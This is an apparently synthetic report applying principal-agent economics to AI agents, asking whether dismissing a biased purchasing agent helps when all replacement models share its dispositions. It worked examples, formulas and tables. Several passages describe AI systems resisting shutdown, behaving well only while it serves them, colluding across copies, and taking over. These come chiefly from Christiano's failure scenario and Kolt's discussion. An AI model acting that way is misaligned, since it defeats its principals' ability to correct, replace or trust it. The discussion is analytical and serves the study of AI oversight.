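# Dismissing an AI agent when every available replacement behaves the same way

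## How the power to dismiss limits what an agent costs its principal

In economics, a principal is a person or organization that delegates work to an agent and can dismiss that agent. Agents seldom act exactly as their principals would wish, and the value the principal loses as a result is called the agency loss. The power to dismiss is one of the oldest ways to limit this loss. Today the agent may be a language model that acts through software tools, and its possible replacements may be other language models with much the same training. Whether dismissal still limits the agency loss then depends on how it limited the loss in the first place.

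Suppose a manufacturer has handed its routine purchasing to an AI agent. After some months, the managers notice that a few suppliers get most of the orders, even for parts that others sell for less, and they discuss replacing the agent. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that agents buying on people's behalf could be systematically biased toward certain marketplaces. If many small buyers shared such a bias, it would distort market prices, because it would not cancel out as independent, random mistakes would.

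The managers could start by watching the agent more closely. In *Theory of the Firm*, the classic account of what delegation costs, Jensen and Meckling (1976) count three items: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on "bonding" (guarantees of good conduct, or of compensation for bad), and the "residual loss" that remains after both. This report calls the residual loss "agency loss". Monitoring, as they define it, includes budget restrictions, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation, so a cap on order size or a rule that every order needs three quotes would count. These measures all cost money, and past some point the firm does better to accept the remaining loss or find another agent.

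### The replacement limit

Jensen and Meckling argued that competition from other potential managers limits how far a corporate manager without a controlling stake in the firm can stray from the owners' interests. They wrote that the size of the divergence will be "directly related to the cost of replacing the manager". They expected it to be small where the job needs little knowledge specific to the firm, the owners can easily judge performance, and searching for a successor costs little.

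This comes down to a simple rule. A rational principal keeps the incumbent as long as

*incumbent's agency loss ≤ expected agency loss under a replacement + switching cost*

The switching cost is the money, time and work the principal loses by changing agents. For the manufacturer, it would include connecting a new agent to the ordering system, rewriting instructions that staff had fitted to the old agent's behavior, and checking the first few hundred orders by hand. If the managers expect a replacement to lose them $10,000 over the coming year and switching would cost $5,000, they gain by dismissing the current agent only if they expect it to lose them more than $15,000 over that year.

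The $15,000 is an upper limit on the loss, and a good agent may cost far less. The limit applies only to losses the managers can see. If the true loss is $18,000 but their audits find only $12,000 of it, they keep the agent. This is why easy evaluation matters so much in Jensen and Meckling's account.

The firm pays the switching cost once, while the agency loss recurs every year. Over two years the same figures give a ceiling of $25,000, or $12,500 a year. As the managers look further ahead, the yearly ceiling approaches $10,000 but never falls below it. Even if switching were free, the principal could not use the threat of dismissal to push the loss below what it would expect to lose with the next agent. That expected loss is higher if the incumbent's failings suggest that the other candidates share them.

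When manufacturers all buy through the same model, competition presumably can't do what dismissal cannot, because it won't drive out firms with bad purchasing agents. Jensen and Meckling observed that a firm with human managers does not lose its place in the market because of agency costs if its competitors all bear costs as high as its own.

### Discipline through the market for managers

Jensen and Meckling relied mainly on the firm's investors to control managers. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, doubted that investors would do this, since someone who spreads money over many firms has little reason to oversee any one of them. He argued that the main discipline comes from the market for managers, inside and outside the firm. Subordinates gain by being promoted past a boss who shirks. The board of directors offers a relatively inexpensive way to replace top managers,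 with an outside takeover as the last resort. Above all, a manager's record determines what he can earn later.

Fama worked this out in a small model. A manager's measured output in any year is an expected level, which drifts at random as talents and tastes change, plus some noise. Employers set each year's wage at their best estimate of his output, and that estimate is a weighted average of past results:

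*wage this year = (1 − φ) × output last year + φ(1 − φ) × output two years ago + φ²(1 − φ) × output three years ago + …*

The number φ lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the measurement is noisier relative to real changes in the manager. Whatever its value, the weights add up to 1, so a manager who slacks off and produces $100 less this year loses the whole $100 in later wages. With φ at 0.5, the manager loses $50 next year, $25 the year after, and so on. Fama, who sets interest rates at zero to simplify the sum, called this full "settling up" after the fact. The lower wages may come from another firm, so the employer who suffered the shirking may not be the one who recovers the money.

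Fama set three conditions for this result. Employers must have something to learn about the manager from past performance, they must use what they learn sensibly, and the wage revisions must be large enough to outweigh the temptation. The last condition can fail for someone near the end of a career. With φ at 0.5 and two working years left, the manager in the example pays back only $75. A language model draws no wage, so this mechanism doesn't apply to it without some substitute for the wage.

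### Selection and deterrence

The power to dismiss an agent can help a principal in two ways. The selection effect is the gain from replacing the agent with a better one. The deterrent effect is the gain from the agent behaving better to avoid dismissal.

Suppose the purchasing agent costs the manufacturer $18,000 a year, all of it visible, when the ceiling is $15,000. The power to dismiss the agent can leave the managers $3,000 better off in two ways. The first is selection, in which they replace the agent, paying $5,000 for the change and expecting to lose $10,000 under the newcomer. The second is deterrence, in which the agent foresees this, favours its preferred suppliers a little less, and brings its cost down to $15,000 without being replaced.

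Selection and deterrence have different requirements. Selection requires a candidate who is better than the current agent by more than the switching cost. The agent need not know or care about the threat of dismissal, so a firm selects in this sense when it replaces a leaky pump with a sound one. Deterrence works only if the agent can anticipate dismissal, would lose something by it, and is able to act otherwise. The threat must also be credible, meaning that the principal would find it worth carrying out. In the example, the better candidate makes the threat credible, so deterrence depends on selection, although economists also have a model in which employers discipline workers who are all alike.

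With human managers, sorting and warning usually occur together. In Fama's account, employers in the labour market treat a bad year as evidence about both a manager's talent and his taste for perquisites, and the lower wage that follows both sorts managers and warns them. With an AI agent, one effect can occur without the other, because differences in quality between candidates have a different origin.

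### What "dismissing" a language model can mean

A model's developer is the company that trains it. The developer first trains a base model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which yields hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds to input. It then fine-tunes the model to work as an assistant by training it further on a smaller set of examples or rewards. Filters and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users generally do not see, also shape the output. The vendor is the company that sells access to the model, and may be the developer or another firm reselling the developer's model. Hadfield and Koh add that customers can often fine-tune a commercial model on their own data, and that some developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone can run and modify these "open-weight" models. They also warn that nobody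 can be sure what the finished agent is optimizing, because a developer cannot write down a complete set of rewards, just as an employer cannot write a complete contract.

A disposition is a model's stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. Dispositions include values, habits and characteristic errors, and they come mostly from training. If the purchasing agent's favouritism is a disposition, the effect of "dismissing" the agent depends on which of three things the managers do.

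A principal might stop the running copy of an agent and start a new one. A running copy consists of the model's parameters and the text it is working from, such as instructions, documents and notes from earlier orders. Restarting clears the notes, which would help if the trouble came from, say, a supplier's brochure copied into them. It doesn't change the parameters, so a disposition that comes from them returns in the new copy and is also present in every other copy the principal is running. A firm that fires one of ten biased human buyers has nine left, but if it stops and restarts one of ten copies of a biased model, it still has ten. Hadfield and Koh similarly point out that if many firms use copies of one agent, those copies could make correlated mistakes that do not average out across the economy.

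The managers might go further and change the model, moving to the developer's newer one or to a version with different fine-tuning. The replacement has different parameters and can have different dispositions. Much of the surrounding software may still work, which keeps switching costs down. But the same company made both models, perhaps using much of the same data and many of the same methods.

Changing the developer also replaces the company that made those choices. It will often be the most expensive of the three, because the firm's instructions, integrations and staff habits are built around one company's products. Changing only the vendor does much less than it may appear to. If two resellers offer the same model, switching between them changes the firm's contract but not the agent's dispositions.

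Only a change of model or developer can alter the agent's dispositions, and neither guarantees it. A manager who restarts the agent every week has in one sense dismissed it each time, but the restarts don't select for different dispositions.

### Principal-agent theory applied to AI

Legal scholars and computer scientists have recently used this theory to study AI agents, but they disagree about how much of it applies. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, treats the alignment problem, the difficulty of building AI agents that pursue their goals reliably and safely, as a principal-agent problem in the economists' sense. The law defines "agent" more narrowly. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the leading American summary of the common law of agency, computer programs are at present instruments of the people who use them and cannot themselves be agents, although Kolt cites scholars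 who dispute this.

Kolt lists termination among the tools of enforcement, alongside legal penalties and informal sanctions such as loss of reputation. All of them deter breaches by punishing the agent. He doubts that they suit AI agents, which do not by default value money or freedom. Termination can also have a high switching cost when much depends on the agent. Building self-interest into the agent would give it something to lose, but Kolt thinks this could backfire, because an agent with its own resources to protect has a conflict of interest with its principal, and one that values its own freedom has a reason to resist being shut down. He notes a counterargument by the legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira that the companies producing AI may care a good deal about reputation and could perhaps train their agents to take it into account.

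Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) are more hopeful in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. They consider systems in which a person or a supervising model assigns tasks to other models, and argue that principal-agent theory applies wherever the agent has information the principal lacks and their goals conflict. They find this information gap almost everywhere, because an agent sees documents its supervisor never reads, its parameters are hard to interpret, and it may show little or none of its reasoning. They borrow from economics the distinction between adverse selection, where the agent's type is hidden before the principal engages it, and moral hazard, where its actions are hidden afterwards. Dismissing an agent of the wrong type addresses adverse selection, while deterrence addresses moral hazard.

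Rauba and colleagues propose changing the rules to reward good conduct. They give the example of a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard the miner works. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage the miner shirks, and the owner expects $1,000. With a $100 bonus for a good find, the miner does better by working hard, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433. Rauba and colleagues also address the objection that language models may not be rational in the way the theory assumes. They reply that developers explicitly train the models to optimize objective functions, so the assumption fits models better than it fits people.

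The reply is incomplete. Training rewards shape a model's parameters during training. A bonus or dismissal that comes later, when a customer is using the model, affects its conduct only if the model already acts to gain or avoid such things. The miner example works only because the miner wants the $100.

Even a model that responded to threats might be unable to do what its principal wanted. Kolt argues that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, whereas the classic theory is concerned with faults of motivation. For instance, a customer-service agent gives out wrong information about company policy because it has met a situation unlike those in its training. If the purchasing agent overlooks cheaper suppliers because it misreads their catalogues, threats won't make it read them correctly, and the managers can gain only by finding a model that reads better.

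## The case that dismissal is an empty threat when all substitutes are alike

Suppose the manufacturer's managers audit a full year of orders and put the cost of the purchasing agent's favouritism at $40,000. Suppose also that every other model they could use has the same disposition to the same degree. A replacement would cost them $40,000 a year too, and changing over would cost another $5,000, so they keep the agent they have. They would decide the same way if the loss were $400,000, because what they expect to lose under a replacement rises dollar for dollar with what they are losing now. The rule for keeping an incumbent becomes

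*incumbent's agency loss ≤ the same agency loss + switching cost*

and this holds at any level of loss. The managers can still cancel the contract whenever they like, and they may have five rival offers on the desk, but no loss is large enough to make cancelling worthwhile.

The cost of doing without AI agents altogether still limits what the managers will tolerate. If human buyers would cost the firm $150,000 a year in all, the managers will not put up with an AI agent whose fees and failings together cost more than that. This limit may be far higher than any that competition between agents would set, and it rises as the firm loses the people who know how to do the work. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed an extreme case in which people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees" and then want to undo it. He said that by then "you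 don't have any other options", and that the system could also stop anyone who tried.

Voters can face the same problem as the managers. Myerson (2006), in *Federalism and Incentives for Success of Democracy*, modelled elections in which changing leaders is costly and voters are unsure how honest politicians are. These voters may keep a corrupt leader because they expect a successor to be corrupt too. *The Failures of Electoral Accountability for Corruption*, a dissertation on Brazil and other countries, argues that real voters who think all parties are equally bad at dealing with corruption tend to ignore it when judging a government, even when the issue is on their minds. Similarly, a firm choosing among equally biased purchasing agents would presumably choose on price or speed, since the bias would not distinguish one agent from another.

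### Candidates that are only partly alike

Real models differ at least a little, and the argument does not need them to be identical. Let *m* be the average agency loss among candidates, which is also what the managers expect from a candidate they know nothing about. Let *r* be the correlation between candidates, meaning how far one model's bad behavior should raise the expectation that another behaves badly, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). All candidates have the same average and the same spread around it. Once the managers have seen the incumbent lose an amount *l*, they should expect another candidate to lose

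*m + r(l − m)*

At *r* = 0 the incumbent's record tells them nothing about the others, and they expect *m*. At *r* = 1 they expect *l* all over again. In between, their expectation moves the fraction *r* of the way from *m* to *l*. If *s* is the switching cost, dismissal pays only when

*l > m + r(l − m) + s*

Subtracting *m + r(l − m)* from both sides leaves *(1 − r)(l − m) > s*, and so

*l > m + s/(1 − r)*

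Suppose the average loss *m* is 20 and the switching cost *s* is 5, in thousands of dollars over one year, and the incumbent loses 40. With a correlation of 0.6, the managers expect a replacement to lose 32. Switching would save 8 and cost 5, so they dismiss the agent. With a correlation of 0.9, they expect a replacement to lose 38. Switching would then save only 2, so they keep the agent even though it loses twice the average. The loss above which dismissal saves money depends on the correlation and the switching cost as follows.

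| Correlation | Switching cost 5 | Switching cost 1 | Switching cost 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 21 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 32.5 | 22.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 520 | 120 | 20 |
| 1 | never pays | never pays | never pays |

When switching has a cost, the threshold grows without bound as the correlation approaches 1. Correlation raises the threshold by multiplying the switching cost, by 2.5 at a correlation of 0.6 and by 10 at 0.9, so reducing that cost helps most when the candidates are most alike. If switching is free, the threshold stays at 20 for any correlation below 1, because a replacement for a worse-than-average agent is still likely to be slightly better.

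Planning further ahead has a similar effect, since it spreads the switching cost over more years. Over five years, the threshold at a correlation of 0.9 is 30 a year instead of 70. But few firms can plan on keeping one model that long, because developers release new ones every few months.

Suppose losses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. At a correlation of 0, dismissal would pay for the roughly 31% of incumbents who lose more than the threshold of 25. At 0.6, the threshold is 32.5 and about 11% exceed it. At 0.9, the threshold is 70, five standard deviations above the average, and about one incumbent in 3.5 million exceeds it. Averaged over all possible incumbents, the right to dismiss once is worth about $2,000 a year at a correlation of 0, about $200 at 0.6 and practically nothing at 0.9.

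The correlation depends partly on how much the principal already knows about the candidates as a group. In *Trust in Political Institutions and Electoral Accountability*, Lockwood and Le (2026) model elections in which citizens are unsure what share of politicians are good. Each citizen watches an incumbent before voting for the first time. A bad act lowers the citizen's opinion of both the incumbent and the pool from which any challenger comes, and the second effect partly offsets the first. The number κ measures how precise a citizen's beliefs about the pool are, and the correlation the citizen perceives between two politicians is 1/(κ + 1). As beliefs become more precise, this correlation falls toward 0. Bad incumbents then behave well more often, and voters get better at keeping good incumbents where good and bad politicians act differently.

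More knowledge would help the manufacturer in the same way, but only up to a point. Suppose the managers have seen dozens of models at work and know that purchasing agents currently lose about 40 on average. They learn nothing new about the rest from one more bad agent, so the switching cost is no longer multiplied and they dismiss any agent that loses more than 45. But they still lose about 40, because that loss is common to all the candidates.

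### Why more vendors add little

A firm with several vendors to choose from need not pick a replacement at random. It can test them all and take the best. To see what this gains, it helps to split each candidate's loss into a part that all candidates share and a part of its own:

*loss = m + spread × (√r × shared part + √(1 − r) × individual part)*

The shared part and the individual part are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is a standard way to write equally correlated normal variables. *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026), a statistics paper, uses it for a different purpose. The managers cannot avoid the shared part by choosing carefully, since every candidate has it. They can gain only from differences in the individual part, and those differences matter less as the correlation rises.

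Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to obtain averages for the best of *n* correlated candidates from the averages for uncorrelated ones. The best of *n* candidates beats the average candidate by an expected

*spread × √(1 − r) × c*

where *c* is 1.163 for five candidates and 1.539 for ten. With a spread of 10 and no correlation, five vendors give a gain of 11.6 and ten give 15.4. At a correlation of 0.9 the gains are 3.7 and 4.9. Both are below the switching cost of 5, so managers with an average incumbent would lose by changing, even if all ten vendors let them run free and perfectly accurate tests. It would take an eleventh vendor to break even. Five vendors whose models had a correlation of 0.6 would give 7.4, which is more than ten vendors give at 0.9.

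The argument is weaker when the incumbent is worse than average, because the managers then gain both by leaving a bad agent and by choosing a good one. At a correlation of 0.9, testing five vendors lowers the dismissal threshold from 70 to about 33, and testing ten lowers it to about 21. These reductions depend on cheap and accurate tests. If each trial costs $1,000, testing five vendors costs $5,000 and gains only $3,700. Accuracy is also hard to achieve, because at this correlation the part of the losses that differs between candidates has a standard deviation of only about $3,200 a year. If the trial errors have the same standard deviation, the gain from picking the apparent best of five falls to about $2,600.

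### What the calculation assumes

The figures for the best of *n*, and for how often dismissal is worthwhile, depend on the normal distribution. The threshold requires only that the loss managers expect from a replacement be a linear function of the incumbent's loss, which is true for normal variables but not for all others. Suppose that most models differ slightly but a few have a severe defect of their own. A very large loss would suggest such a defect, so the managers could expect a replacement to be close to average, and dismissal would be worthwhile sooner than the formula suggests. If the rare severe defects instead come from something all the models share, such as a common source of training data, a very large loss gives the managers more reason than a moderate one to expect large losses from the other candidates, and dismissal becomes worthwhile later or never.

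A second assumption is that dispositions are fixed. If a developer can correct the favouritism with an update, the managers may do better to complain and wait than to switch. If an update can also make a good model worse, the managers' trial results go out of date.

The managers must also be able to observe the loss. If the measured losses are partly due to luck, the managers should expect even the incumbent to do better next year, so they have less reason to replace it. When luck accounts for half the variation in measured losses, the threshold at a correlation of 0.9 rises from 70 to 120. The managers may not notice some losses at all. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano expects that AI systems could make the world hard for people to understand, because they are numerous, think fast and have seen far more data about their fields than any person. He adds that people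 may even leave the job of understanding a field to AI systems.

If the managers had a second model with the same blind spot audit the first, it would pass the same orders. Comparing the agent's record with those of other firms' agents would make its favouritism look normal. "Defense in depth" means stacking safety measures so that some still hold when others fail, and Dung and Mai (2025) point out that its success depends on how correlated the failures are.

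### Competition among equally faulty products

So far the customer has known how alike the candidates are. The economist Albert Hirschman considered customers who do not know this in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), his book on the choice between leaving an organization ("exit") and complaining to it ("voice"). If several firms sell equally faulty versions of a product, and the faults appear only in use, a disappointed customer may try one brand after another in search of a better one that nobody makes. Hirschman argued that this suits the producers, because customers who keep switching do not press anyone for improvements.

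Vendors may not notice a problem in their sales. Suppose three vendors of purchasing agents have 300 customers each, and every year 60 customers leave each vendor over its agent's favouritism and split evenly between the other two. Each vendor loses 60 customers and gains 60, so its revenue is unchanged, whereas employers in Fama's labour market pay a manager less after a bad year. At $5,000 a switch, the 180 departing customers together spend $900,000 a year and get the same favouritism from their new agents.

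Hirschman thought that customers with nowhere else to go might complain more, and so be more likely to get the fault fixed. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* gives a reason to doubt this. In his model, exit causes losses that an organization's leaders may prevent by choosing better policies, and voice gives members a share of what the two sides gain by avoiding exit. A vendor that can replace each departing customer with one from a rival gains little by keeping anyone, so complaints, like dismissal, would have little effect.

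Hirschman's argument depends on customers not knowing that all the brands share the fault. Once they learn this, they will stop searching, like the managers who keep a $40,000 agent because the next one would cost as much. Customers put little pressure on a developer to correct a fault that its competitors share, whether they overestimate the differences between models and switch too often or judge them correctly and hardly switch at all.

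### Failures that come all at once

A biased purchasing agent costs its principal a little with every order, whereas Christiano has worried about agents that work well for years and then fail together. *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019) describes a society that hands more and more of its work to AI systems, some of which come to seek influence for themselves and behave well only as long as that serves them. Eventually society would be unable to recover from a "correlated automation failure". For example, an automated company might take its owners' money and disappear, while an automated police force resisted being shut down.

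If only one of these systems failed, its principal could replace it. When they all fail together, there is no working replacement, and the switching cost is highest because every principal is trying to switch at once. The principals would also have had no warning from the threshold formula, since each agent's observed loss was low until the day of the failure.

Christiano did not think this was the most likely outcome. In the comments under the post, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they didn't, he thought they could still probably avoid the most overt failures, as long as they had access to some AI that behaved well, even if some companies built AI that did not. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, could imagine a world where AI systems take over some centers of power and people keep control of the others. In both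 cases the correlation is below 1, and someone still has an agent that behaves well.

The economist Robin Hanson objected to the whole scenario in Overcoming Bias' *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, arguing that the large literature on principals and agents offers no support for losses on that scale. He thought it more plausible that agency losses grow roughly in proportion to the work people delegate. He said agency is harder when, among other things, agents are "more unique" or can coordinate easily. By that reasoning, similarity between models makes each agent less special, which should help the principal, but it may also make it easier for agents to act together.

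The main benefit of having many similar agents is a lower price. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, a post about the dispute between Hanson and Christiano, uses "agency rents" to measure what the agency problem costs the principal. Hanson describes these as the extra that agents can earn when the principal and rival agents cannot see everything they know and do. He separates them from agency failure, in which the principal gets less of what it wants. Competition between identical candidates can reduce the rents, so the manufacturer may pay very little for its purchasing agent, but it cannot reduce a loss caused by a disposition that all the candidates share.

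### An objection: the calculation covers only selection

In every formula above, the incumbent's loss is a fixed number that the managers discover and the agent cannot change. Dismissal can then help only by bringing in a better agent, so it doesn't help when none is available. The calculation leaves out deterrence, which in some economic models works even when all workers are identical.

Elections offer some evidence that a poor pool of candidates need not lead to poor conduct. In Myerson's model, good and corrupt government are different equilibria of the same game, so the same politicians and voters could end up with either, depending on what they expect of each other. *Federal Democracy in the Laboratory* (2016) adapted the model for an experiment. Corrupt leaders lost office more often under a federal system, as Myerson's theory suggests. But even when there was only a central government,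 and so no provincial leaders with records of their own to offer as alternatives, the subjects settled into a pattern in which leaders acted responsively and won re-election.

A language model may gain nothing by staying in use, unlike the leaders in such a game, who gain by staying in office. But if a model responds to the prospect of dismissal, other models could share that disposition. The candidates could then be exactly alike, with a correlation of 1, and still cause their principals little loss.

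## The case that identical agents can still be disciplined by dismissal

One of the best-known economic models of dismissal assumes that all workers are alike. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) described a labour market in which every worker dislikes effort equally and employers notice only some of the shirking. Replacing a shirker brings in nobody better, so dismissal has no selection effect. The threat of being fired can still make people work, as long as losing the job would leave them worse off.

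"Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device" (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) begins with a market where the threat of dismissal fails. If everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one, a fired worker can immediately start elsewhere on the same pay. He loses nothing by being fired, so he shirks, and so does everyone else. One firm can give its workers something to lose by paying more than the others. But if raising wages is profitable for one firm, it is profitable for all, and once they have all done so, none pays more than the others. At the higher wage, though, firms want fewer workers, and some people are unemployed. A fired worker then has to wait for another job even if every firm pays the same, and the prospect of that wait deters him from shirking.

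### The no-shirking condition

Let *e* be what a year of effort costs a worker, expressed in money, and let *q* be the yearly rate at which employers catch someone who shirks. At *q* = 1, catching a shirker takes a year on average. *V<sub>S</sub>* is the value today of everything a shirker with a job can expect from then on, and *V<sub>U</sub>* is the same for someone without a job. Workers make an effort only if

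*q × (V<sub>S</sub> − V<sub>U</sub>) ≥ e*

The left side is a shirker's expected yearly loss from dismissal, and the right side is the effort he saves by shirking. If he could find an equally good job at once, *V<sub>S</sub>* would equal *V<sub>U</sub>* and the left side would be zero, however closely his employer watched him.

Shapiro and Stiglitz turned this into the lowest wage at which nobody shirks:

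*w ≥ w̄ + e + (e/q) × (b/u + r)*

Here *w* is the yearly wage, *w̄* is the unemployment benefit, *b* is the yearly rate at which jobs end for reasons other than shirking, *u* is the unemployment rate, and *r* is the yearly rate at which workers discount the future. The first two terms on the right compensate the worker for giving up the benefit and making an effort. The last term is a premium that makes the job worth keeping.

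Suppose effort costs a worker $5,000 a year, the unemployment benefit is $20,000, the detection rate is 1, jobs last ten years on average (*b* = 0.1), and the discount rate is 5%. The wage that prevents shirking then depends on how long a fired worker would have to look for another job.

| Unemployment rate | Average search for a new job | Lowest wage that prevents shirking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 months | $30,250 |
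| 5% | 6 months | $35,250 |
| 1% | 5 weeks | $75,250 |
| 0.1% | 4 days | $525,250 |
| 0 | none | no wage is enough |

In every row except the last, losing the job costs the worker $5,000, the least that will deter him from shirking at this detection rate. If he can find new work quickly, a few weeks without a job will cost him that much only if the wage is very high. With better monitoring, employers can pay less. If they caught shirkers twice as fast, the premium at 5% unemployment would fall from $10,250 to $5,125.

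Unemployment is only one way a worker can lose from being dismissed. Shapiro and Stiglitz also mention the costs of searching and moving, and the loss of skills that are useful only in the old job. If these losses are large enough, people may work hard even at full employment. A bad reputation could have the same effect, but not among identical workers. The next employer knows that a fired worker is no worse than anyone else, and infers only that the last firm paid too little to make effort worthwhile. Fama's settling up, in which a bad year lowers a manager's later wages, therefore does not occur in this market.

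They also considered a bond, a sum that the worker deposits and forfeits if the firm catches him shirking. One difficulty is that the firm could then profit by accusing an honest worker. Similarly, if a vendor posted a bond for its purchasing agent, the manufacturer would gain by falsely reporting favouritism.

### A rule for any agent

Without the wages and the unemployment, the condition becomes a rule that could apply to any agent that responds to consequences. The agent behaves if

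*chance of being caught × what dismissal costs the agent ≥ what misbehaviour gains it*

If the manufacturer's audits catch favouritism one time in five, deterring the purchasing agent requires that it lose at least five times as much from dismissal as it gains from the favouritism. The correlation between candidates determines when dismissal is worthwhile as a way of finding a better agent, but it does not affect this threshold, so a hundred copies of one model would all behave well if each had enough to lose.

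If an agent loses nothing when dismissed, the left side of the rule is zero, and no amount of auditing will deter it. A model that one manufacturer dismisses may keep running for thousands of other customers, like a worker who finds a new job the same afternoon. Experiments on how language models respond to the prospect of replacement are relevant to whether they have anything to lose.

The rule also depends on the principal dismissing every agent it catches. If the managers did so only half the time, an agent would have to lose twice as much from dismissal to be deterred. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's market, firms would fire any shirker they caught, because the only other punishment, a pay cut, would lead the worker to shirk again, and an equally good replacement is waiting. Nobody shirks at the equilibrium wage, so firms never have to carry out the threat.

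### Why voters would punish one of several identical politicians

In another classic model, the principal regularly carries out the threat of dismissal. *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) describes elections in which all candidates have the same abilities and preferences, and everyone knows it. Voters cannot bind themselves in advance, so a threat to remove an officeholder works only if they are willing to carry it out on election day. Candidates cannot bind themselves either, and voters ignore their promises.

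Each term, the officeholder first learns how favourable conditions are and then chooses how much effort to make. Voters see only how well they fared, which is effort multiplied by conditions, and they re-elect the officeholder if the result reaches a standard they have set. The officeholder gives up and enjoys the rest of the term if the standard is too high, and can meet it with little effort if it is too low.

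In Ferejohn's example, conditions are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each unit of effort lowers the officeholder's payoff by one unit. Up to a limit, the best standard for voters to set is half the value to the officeholder of staying in office rather than losing it, discounted by one term. The officeholder then meets the standard whenever conditions are above 0.5, and loses office the other half of the time. Voters therefore keep removing officeholders who are no worse than their successors, only because conditions were bad.

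Voters can follow the rule because they lose nothing by doing so if they expect exactly the same from the challenger as from the incumbent. The challenger need not be better or make an attractive offer. As Ferejohn put it, the importance of challengers lies "entirely in their availability".

But the officeholder must have something to lose. Voters can demand more when office is more valuable, and less when a defeated politician is likely to return. Suppose office is worth 0.5 a term and everyone values the next term at 0.9 of the present one. Voters can set the standard for re-election at about 0.26 if a defeated politician never returns, but only at about 0.17 if two parties alternate, so that the loser returns as soon as the other fails. Ferejohn concluded that voters lose control as the number of parties shrinks.

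A manufacturer that can choose between only two purchasing agents has the same difficulty, since it will probably rehire the one it dismissed. More suppliers would help even if they were all alike, because each dismissal would last longer. The benefit of picking the best of several candidates, by contrast, disappears when they are identical.

The principal also needs a single standard. When each voter in Ferejohn's model cares only about his own share, the officeholder can satisfy whichever majority demands least and ignore the rest. Suppose five department heads vote on whether to renew the purchasing agent, and each looks only at his own department's savings. The agent needs to please only the three who ask for least. The other two lower their demands to get into the majority, and the heads keep undercutting one another until nobody asks for anything. Voters avoid this by judging the officeholder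 on their combined total, as the department heads could by judging the agent on the whole firm's savings.

Ferejohn also assumed that incumbents and challengers do not collude, which he thought plausible when there are many challengers. If two candidates agreed to take turns in office, both could do very little. Having many candidates may offer less protection when they are copies of one model, because they might arrive at the same strategy without any agreement.

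### What small differences and switching costs do to the threat

Voters in Ferejohn's model are willing to punish poor performance because they are indifferent between the incumbent and a challenger. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, Fearon (1999) defined accountability as a relationship in which one person has an obligation to act for another, who has the power to sanction or reward. This definition covers company boards and employees as well as politicians. He argued that once politicians differ, however slightly, voters who look ahead will use their votes to choose good types and will no longer punish poor performance for its own sake.

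For example, suppose the managers announce that they will dismiss any purchasing agent that loses them more than $30,000 a year. If switching is free and all agents are the same, they lose nothing by carrying out the threat. But suppose the current agent loses $35,000, and the managers have come to believe that the only available replacement would lose $35,100. Dismissing the current agent would now cost them $100 a year, so they keep it. An agent that could foresee this would have no reason to stay within the $30,000 limit.

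Poor performance still matters on this view, as evidence of what the incumbent will do next. An officeholder may behave well to look like a good type, so voters can select and deter at the same time. But they can no longer set whatever standard would draw out the most effort, because a threat to remove the incumbent is credible only if they will want to carry it out when the time comes. Since no two AI models from different developers are exactly alike, managers who choose between developers will rarely be indifferent.

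If switching agents costs anything, the managers are no longer indifferent between keeping the current agent and replacing it with an identical one. Even if the switch cost only $1, they would lose that dollar by carrying out the threat of dismissal, so managers who care only about future results would keep the current agent.

The threat of dismissal can still discipline an agent when there is a small switching cost, if the principal is uncertain about the candidates. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) consider a pool of politicians who look the same to voters. Some are good and always make an effort, while the rest are opportunists who like office and dislike work. They set the value to the voter of a term of effort at 1, and assume that the cost of replacing an incumbent is less than both the share of good politicians and the share of opportunists. If one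 politician in ten is good, the cost must be below 0.1. The largest permissible cost falls toward zero as the pool comes closer to containing only one type.

Even then, discipline is not assured. When effort is a small burden, performance is easy to judge and politicians care about the future, opportunists may work hard in every term. But under the same conditions they may instead keep getting into office and shirking, depending on what voters and politicians expect of each other. When the conditions are too poor for full discipline, Kartik and colleagues find that voters always end up with a good politician and keep him permanently. This result depends on voters selecting good politicians, so it would not help a principal whose candidates were all opportunists.

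Expectations could also make it worthwhile to replace one identical agent with another. Suppose everyone expects an agent that has broken the rules to go on losing $40,000 a year if the managers keep it, and a newcomer to lose $20,000. The managers then gain $15,000 in the first year by switching, after paying $5,000 for the change. Both agents can have the same disposition, as long as it is to work hard at the start and give up after a failure. Two copies of a language model could differ in this way only if the old copy had access to its history and that history changed its conduct.

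The managers might also dismiss an agent to influence how its successors behave. If one dismissal led later agents to lose $2,000 less a year, it would recover its $5,000 cost in two and a half years. This would work only if the later agents learned about the dismissal, believed that the managers would do it again, and cared about being dismissed.

### Would the losses stay modest?

In his Overcoming Bias post criticizing Christiano's scenario, Hanson also argued more generally that agents remain manageable. Economists' models usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, yet these models typically yield limited losses. He added that the literature has not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. He gave the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He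 thought it not at all obvious that the child would do better with less capable people.

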